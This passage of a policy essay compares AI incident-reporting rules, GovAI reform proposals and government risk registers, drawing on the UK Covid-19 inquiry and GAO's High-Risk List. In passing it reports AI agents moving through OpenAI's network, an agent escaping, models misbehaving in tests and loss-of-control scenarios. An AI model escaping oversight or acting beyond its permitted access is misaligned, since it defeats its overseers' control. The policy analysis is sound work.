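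Under that definition, the Hugging Face attack would clearly count, and so might the agents' movement through OpenAI's network in June. The guidance also covers the response, asking companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, find the root cause and strengthen controls before a system resumes work. Following that last step properly could have kept OpenAI's agents offline after the repairs of early July.

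However, the guidance is voluntary, and the task force's demand seems to rest on political pressure. AI companies may well comply, because the federal government has other ways to pressure them, such as its contracts with them. But an agency could not enforce the guidance against a company that reports late or restarts a system too early.

### Whether reports discipline companies without enforcement

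Hoefer argues that incident reports are useful to others besides the office that receives them. Evaluators can test new models for failures that have already happened. Standards bodies can see which precautions work, and insurers can learn which controls reduce risk. Courts can distinguish a failure that a company should have foreseen from one that was new. Each of these uses could lead companies to take more care without a regulator ordering them to.

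Suppose an insurer charges a developer $20 million a year and learns from reports that companies with a tested shutdown procedure have half as many costly incidents. It might offer the developer a $5 million discount for having one. That would be five times California's maximum fine for a violation, and the developer would get it for adopting a control that reduces harm rather than for filing reports on time.

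This can work only if the reports reach the people who would use them. California and New York exempt incident reports from public records requests. According to CalMatters (2025), the reports California shares with lawmakers may also omit what companies call trade secrets. The public gets an anonymized summary once a year, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. An insurer could learn from the summary that incidents had increased, but not which company had them or which control had failed.

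Some of the secrecy has good reasons. A report that explains how an agent escaped could help others repeat the attack. Hoefer also points out that a frank account of what engineers knew, and when, is as useful for suing the company as for preventing the next incident. If reports are public, companies may therefore be less frank, like the doctors who opposed public reporting of medical errors.

Europe's experience with social media offers some support for Hoefer. The Commission began enforcing the Digital Services Act against the largest online platforms in 2023, and its early cases led to no fines in the first year, but Christoph says that platforms took the law more seriously once officials began asking detailed questions. Those officials could fine a company up to 6% of its turnover, however, so the platforms were responding to the threat of enforcement. The example is therefore weaker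 evidence that reporting works when the office receiving the reports can only read them.

The events of summer 2026 are hard to interpret for the same reason. OpenAI tightened its procedures after the Hugging Face attack, but it was also facing lawsuits, an attorney general's investigation and worldwide press coverage. Confidential reports would not have produced most of that pressure. In August, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said California's rules should go beyond reporting. Its support may be sincere, although stricter rules can also be harder for smaller competitors to meet.

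### Proposals for investigations and checked repairs

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara of September 2026, uses the Hugging Face case to argue for seven changes to American and European rules. Four of them would improve what officials learn:

- Companies would have to report near misses.
- The rules would cover training, evaluation and internal use, not only released products.
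- Investigators would have more reliable ways to tell which agent did what.
- Developers would have to preserve specified data.

A fifth proposal is to test safe harbours, which protect companies from some penalties if they report early and frankly. This responds to the problem Hoefer describes, but if the protection is too broad, a company could use a quick report to avoid responsibility for a danger it had ignored for months. One possible compromise is to protect the report itself while leaving the company liable for what it did before the incident.

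The remaining two proposals concern what happens after a report. Serious incidents and near misses would lead to a mandatory independent investigation. It could examine the decision of 27 June, which METR and Redwood's inquiry left out, provided that the law rather than the company set the questions.

Developers would also have to plan how to fix the failure, and someone would check that they had fixed it and make sure other developers learned the lessons. This is the proposal most likely to reduce harm directly, because current state law lets a company report an incident on time and leave the fault in place. The check would be worth little unless it tested whether the model still misbehaves. An inspector who confirmed only that OpenAI had removed the message board and closed the agents' route to the internet would have approved its early July repairs.

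Near-miss reports could also overwhelm the people who receive them, because AI models often misbehave in tests. If five developers each sent 20 reports a week and each report took an official a full day to assess, the work would occupy 20 people, more than half of the 36 in the EU's enforcement unit in August. A regulator would need to sort the reports by urgency and reserve full investigations for the serious ones, as GovAI recommends.

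The seven proposals would not, on their own, let an official halt a dangerous test during the investigation. American drug regulators, by comparison, could withdraw a medicine when negotiations with its manufacturer failed. An inspector who can only write another report cannot stop a developer from restarting a system after a failed repair.

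## Inquiries and audits of government risk registers

A national government that lists a danger in its risk register can pass laws, spend money and give orders in response, often over years, whereas an official who receives a report about a dangerous AI test may have no power to stop it. Britain's register is a useful test of whether such powers and time are enough. Officials ranked pandemic influenza as the country's most serious civil emergency risk from 2005 until just before Covid-19, and a public inquiry has since examined what they did about it.

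### How the UK register is made

The UK government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes an external version, the National Risk Register. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (UK Government, 2026), came out on 14 July. It contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026).

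Each risk has a lead government department, usually the one that handles the subject day to day. The health department leads on pandemics, for example, and the energy department leads on national power cuts. The lead department describes a reasonable worst case, meaning the worst version of the event that is still plausible, and scores its likelihood and impact. Panels of outside experts then challenge the result.

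Likelihood runs from 1 (below 0.2%) to 5 (above 25%). It covers the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but only two years for deliberate attacks, because those threats change faster. Impact runs from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic) and depends on the worst effects across seven areas, including human welfare, the economy and essential services.

A pandemic caused by an unknown disease scores 4 for likelihood, or 5–25%, and 5 for impact. An older estimate gives a similar likelihood. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, quotes a briefing that officials gave Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018. They put the chance of a flu pandemic at 3% a year because there had been three in the 20th century. At that rate, the chance of at least one in five years is about 14% (1 − 0.97⁵).

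### What an entry obliges anyone to do

The UK Government says it plans for each risk in the classified assessment through a lead department. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) requires that department to make sure suitable arrangements exist for planning, response and recovery. But an entry in the register does not come with a budget, a deadline or a required number of hospital beds. The steps the guide suggests to businesses and charities, such as planning for long staff absences, are only examples. Councils, hospitals and the emergency services have a legal duty to plan for emergencies, but that duty comes from the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 and would exist without the register.

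Ministers decide separately whether to pay for preparation, and they have little incentive to do so. If a pandemic has a 3% chance of starting each year, a programme that costs £1 billion a year pays for itself if it lowers the cost of a pandemic by about £33 billion (£1 billion ÷ 0.03). Covid-19 cost Britain many times that. But in 97 years out of 100 no pandemic starts, and the minister who paid for the programme can't point to any benefit from it.

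A small British budget for pandemic studies suggests how little a high ranking on a risk register can guarantee. Scientists can design studies in advance and keep them ready to start when a new disease appears. Between 2009 and January 2020, Britain's public funder of health research committed about £3.8 million to nine contracts for such studies. Hallett puts this at £380,000 a year, from a research budget of more than £1 billion.

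### Pandemic planning before Covid-19

The UK's 2019 risk assessment had two scenarios for infectious disease. In the first, a flu pandemic made half the population ill and killed 820,000 people. In the second, a new disease other than flu made 2,000 people ill and killed 200. Officials had based the second on SARS, a coronavirus that caused outbreaks in several countries in 2002 and 2003. They had no scenario for a new disease other than flu that spread as widely as pandemic flu. By June 2023, Covid-19 had killed more than 225,000 people in the UK.

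Because the scenario described a small outbreak, preparations were limited. After an Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the health service set up four centres in England for dangerous airborne diseases, with eight beds in total. For flu, planners assumed that mass illness was unavoidable and concentrated on coping with it. Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister in October 2013 that officials used the risk assessment fairly well for handling emergencies, but only "variably" for preventing them. He made the same point to officials twice in 2014.

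The government also rehearsed outbreaks:

| Exercise | Simulated disease | Needs or gaps identified |
|---|---|---|
| Shipshape, June 2003 | SARS | Contact tracing, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity, a strategy for care homes |
| Ebola surge exercise, March 2015 | Ebola | Specialist centres could manage one patient, but foresaw serious problems with several |
| Alice, February 2016 | MERS, another coronavirus | Trained staff, beds, protective equipment, a plan to expand testing |
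| Cygnus, October 2016 | Influenza | Too little ability to expand health and social care or to manage excess deaths |

Exercise Cygnus was the largest of the four. Over three days, more than 950 people acted out the seventh week of a flu pandemic that affected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. They produced 22 detailed lessons, one of which was that organisations were planning separately. The inquiry heard that the government had completed only eight of the 22 when Covid-19 struck. The government had moved many of the staff responsible to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal.

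Exercise Alice produced 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, a briefing on South Korea's 2015 MERS outbreak, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The health department was supposed to assign each action to somebody, but it never did. Its most senior official, Christopher Wormald, told the inquiry that the department had partly pursued some of them. It did not finish the South Korean briefing or the work on quarantine.

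### Failure to foresee and failure to prepare

Hallett concludes that Britain "prepared for the wrong pandemic". SARS and MERS had already shown that coronaviruses could cause deadly outbreaks, so she rejects the argument, made by several witnesses and departments, that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event too far outside experience for anyone to foresee. Officials had also rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak in Exercise Alice four years before the pandemic, which supports her view. But the exercise had only 50 confirmed cases, so they had foreseen the type of virus but not the scale of the outbreak.

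A better scenario would have given officials a reason to build a system for testing people, tracing their contacts and isolating the infected. It is less clear that a better scenario would have produced more hospital capacity, because Cygnus found a shortage even for the disease they did expect. The flu scenario also had more than three times as many deaths as Covid-19 had caused by June 2023. The two figures are not quite comparable, since the scenario left out countermeasures and the Covid-19 toll came after lockdowns and vaccines. Even so, a health service that was ready for the flu scenario would have had much of what it lacked in 2020.

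Between 2008 and 2019, the risk assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national plan for SARS. When Hallett asked for it, she received only interim plans that two public health agencies had written for their own work. She is not satisfied that a national plan ever existed. These statements gave false assurance to anyone who relied on them.

Northern Ireland's health department recorded in its 2018–19 risk register that health and social care might be unable to respond to an emergency because of inadequate planning. The warning was accurate, and the department was responsible for acting on it, but too little followed. The inquiry heard that the department lacked the resources.

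After their own outbreaks, South Korea and Taiwan prepared much more than Britain, which had largely escaped both SARS and MERS. South Korea added isolation rooms and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. Taiwan could, within days, trace people who might have been exposed to Covid-19 and require them to quarantine. Experiencing an outbreak may have motivated governments to prepare more than a high place on a risk register did, much as American drug laws grew stronger after disasters.

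An official Norwegian commission reported in 2021 that the authorities had known a pandemic was the most likely national crisis but had not prepared for one. Norway nevertheless had a far lower death rate than Britain, and the commission judged that it had handled the pandemic well overall. Ranking the risk correctly did not lead either country to prepare, but a government that acts quickly in an emergency can partly make up for failing to prepare.

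### Dividing responsibility between departments

Hallett argues that a single department cannot prepare a country for an emergency that affects almost everything. Britain's health department had been named as the owner of such a risk, but it would need the Home Office to set up health checks at the borders and the Treasury to pay people to stay at home. Both could have reasonable objections, and the health department had no authority to overrule them.

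She recommended abolishing the lead department model for such emergencies and putting the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government on the prime minister's behalf, in charge. The UK Government (2025) declined to do this but agreed that the centre of government should be stronger, and the Cabinet Office now shares the lead on each of these risks. The government kept the lead departments because they have the expertise and know the people in their sectors, and because it feared that duplicating their work at the centre would cause confusion.

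A central office without specialists would struggle to judge whether a hospital plan was realistic, but shared leadership can leave each side expecting the other to act. A government review in 2022 found that departments were sometimes reluctant to take responsibility and that the Cabinet Office was sometimes reluctant to give it up. The Cabinet Office has since written internal plans that set out when it takes over, which should help if they are clear enough.

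In 2025 the Cabinet Office merged its teams for long-term resilience and immediate crises into one COBR Directorate, named after the government's crisis committee. In 2026, for the first time, a dedicated team set out to find weaknesses in the government's assessment of its 23 emergency capabilities. The Cabinet Office is also planning independent panels to examine preparations for the most serious risks.

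Progress on the scenarios has been slower. In September 2021 the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended planning for a range of scenarios for each risk. The government is still reviewing its method and expects to start applying the lessons in 2027.

### How the register treats AI

The UK government distinguishes acute risks, such as floods and terrorist attacks, from chronic risks, which do damage gradually over many years, and assesses the two by different methods. It treats AI as a chronic risk. Its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 chronic risks, and BAE Systems' *Chronic risk in a digital age* lists the effects of AI's use and capabilities among the four that concern technology and cybersecurity.

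Each lead department also has to show how chronic risks, including AI, could make its own acute risks worse. The UK Government's guide gives the example of cyberattacks, which AI can make faster and easier to launch. The 2026 register added seven risks, none of which is an AI system escaping human control. They include interference in democracy, which Defence Online (2026) mentions along with a range of cyber threats.

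In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the government's next risk register would include loss of control of AI. In the written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) did not say that it would. He pointed instead to a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which does include the scenario. That department therefore comes closest to being responsible for the risk, but Jarvis mentioned no plan, budget or power for dealing with it.

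The same department runs the AI Security Institute. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), another ministerial answer, says the institute exists to deepen understanding of the risks of the most advanced AI and works with national security experts and AI companies. The institute is a research body, not a regulator, so it cannot order a company to stop a test or withdraw a model. The European Commission has some powers of that kind.

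Since the inquiry's report, the government has held its biggest ever pandemic exercise and published a preparedness strategy that runs to 2030. On AI, by contrast, the Cabinet Office says it continues "to explore the challenges these evolving risks could present".

Calling AI a chronic risk makes sense for lost jobs or declining trust in the news, but less so for a sudden event like the attack on Hugging Face. The government could reply that it prepares for consequences that many risks share. A hospital that loses its computers needs the same backup whether a criminal or an AI agent attacked them, and a separate entry for every possible cause would make the register unmanageable.

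Planning for the consequences that different emergencies share is useful, but pandemic planning shows its limits. Flu and Covid-19 shared many consequences, and hospitals needed beds and masks for both. The government still lacked a large testing system because its flu plans had not called for one. An AI system that is out of control may similarly need a specific response, such as an official who can make a company shut down its models within the hour. To prepare for that, planners have to write down the scenario and identify who would give the order.

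### America's High-Risk List

GAO, the watchdog that audited the FDA's drug monitoring, has published a list of troubled areas of American government since 1990, but it cannot order any agency to change. It updates the list at the start of each new Congress. GAO lists an area if it is vulnerable to waste, fraud or mismanagement, or needs a major overhaul. The February 2025 edition had 38 areas, including cybersecurity and the oversight of medicines.

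What it can do is publish ratings. It judges each area on five criteria:

- commitment from the agency's leaders
- capacity, meaning enough people and money
- a plan of action
- monitoring of whether the plan works
- demonstrated progress.

Each of the five criteria can be met, partly met or not met, and an area normally has to meet them all to leave the list. Congressional committees hold hearings on the results and can question the officials responsible.

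GAO therefore scores the government's response to a risk, whereas Britain scores the risk itself in its register. Anyone can look up the likelihood and impact of a pandemic there, but the government's assessment of whether it could cope with one is an internal document, so voters and most members of Parliament cannot see whether its ability to cope has improved since the last edition.

GAO credits progress on its listed areas with nearly $759 billion in financial benefits between the 2006 and 2024 financial years, or about $40 billion a year. To claim a benefit, its staff have to document that an agency or Congress acted, usually within the previous two years, and that GAO's work helped cause the action. The dollar estimate has to come from outside GAO.

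These rules prevent the most obvious exaggeration, but GAO is still judging its own influence. It has no comparable set of unlisted problems, and Congress might have made some of the savings anyway. The total also measures money, which is a reasonable outcome to track for wasteful spending but a poor guide to deaths or cyberattacks.

The list has had clear successes and long-running failures. GAO added the risk of a gap in weather satellite data in 2013 and removed it in 2019, after agencies had launched or planned replacement satellites. Medicare and weapons purchasing were on the original list and were still there in 2025. GAO added the health department's leadership of public health emergencies only in January 2022, two years into the pandemic.

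The High-Risk List suggests that a warning without legal force can still lead to action if the same people have to answer for it repeatedly and in public. These warnings do have power behind them, however, because the hearings take place before the legislators who set the agencies' budgets. Britain would probably benefit less from copying the ratings if no parliamentary committee made ministers explain them.

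### Hindsight and the limits of inquiries

A British statutory inquiry can compel people to hand over documents and testify. For the first module, Hallett's team disclosed more than 18,000 documents to the main participants, obtained over 200 witness statements and questioned 68 witnesses. This is a very good way to find out who knew about a danger and what happened to a recommendation. Without those powers, few people outside the health department could have learned that the department had not assigned the actions from Exercise Alice.

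Inquiries are poor at measuring how much harm better preparation would have prevented. Hallett writes only that some of the cost "may have been avoided". Comparisons with South Korea and Taiwan suggest that better preparation helped, but those countries also differed from Britain in geography, public health and recent experience of epidemics.

Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge a decision. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who had been told how a historical event ended thought that ending had been more likely than people who hadn't been told. This effect worked in the government's favour after the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which turned out to be mild. A 2010 review called the response "proportionate and effective". The same review warned that a more severe pandemic would probably have overwhelmed public health staff, but Hallett thinks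 the mild outcome gave governments a false sense of security. In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad still believed the country was among the best prepared in the world.

Hallett guards against hindsight by accepting that nobody could reasonably expect Britain to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on this scale, and that false alarms have downsides too. She also bases many of her criticisms on documents from before the pandemic. Walport's letter dates from 2013, and in July 2019 his successor, Patrick Vallance, warned the Cabinet Office that its method did not properly capture how one risk can set off another.

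Old documents have the same selection problem as case reports of AI failures. Officials have probably failed to learn lessons and answer letters about many of the other risks in the register too. No inquiry has examined most of those files, so nobody can say whether pandemic planning was unusually poor or typical.

A government could make later judgements fairer by publishing, before the next emergency, what it found and what it had left undone. Hallett recommended a report within three months of every exercise and an action plan within six. The UK Government said reports on the largest exercises might take up to 12 months. Exercise Pegasus, a large pandemic exercise, took place in autumn 2025, and the government aimed to deliver its report in winter 2026.
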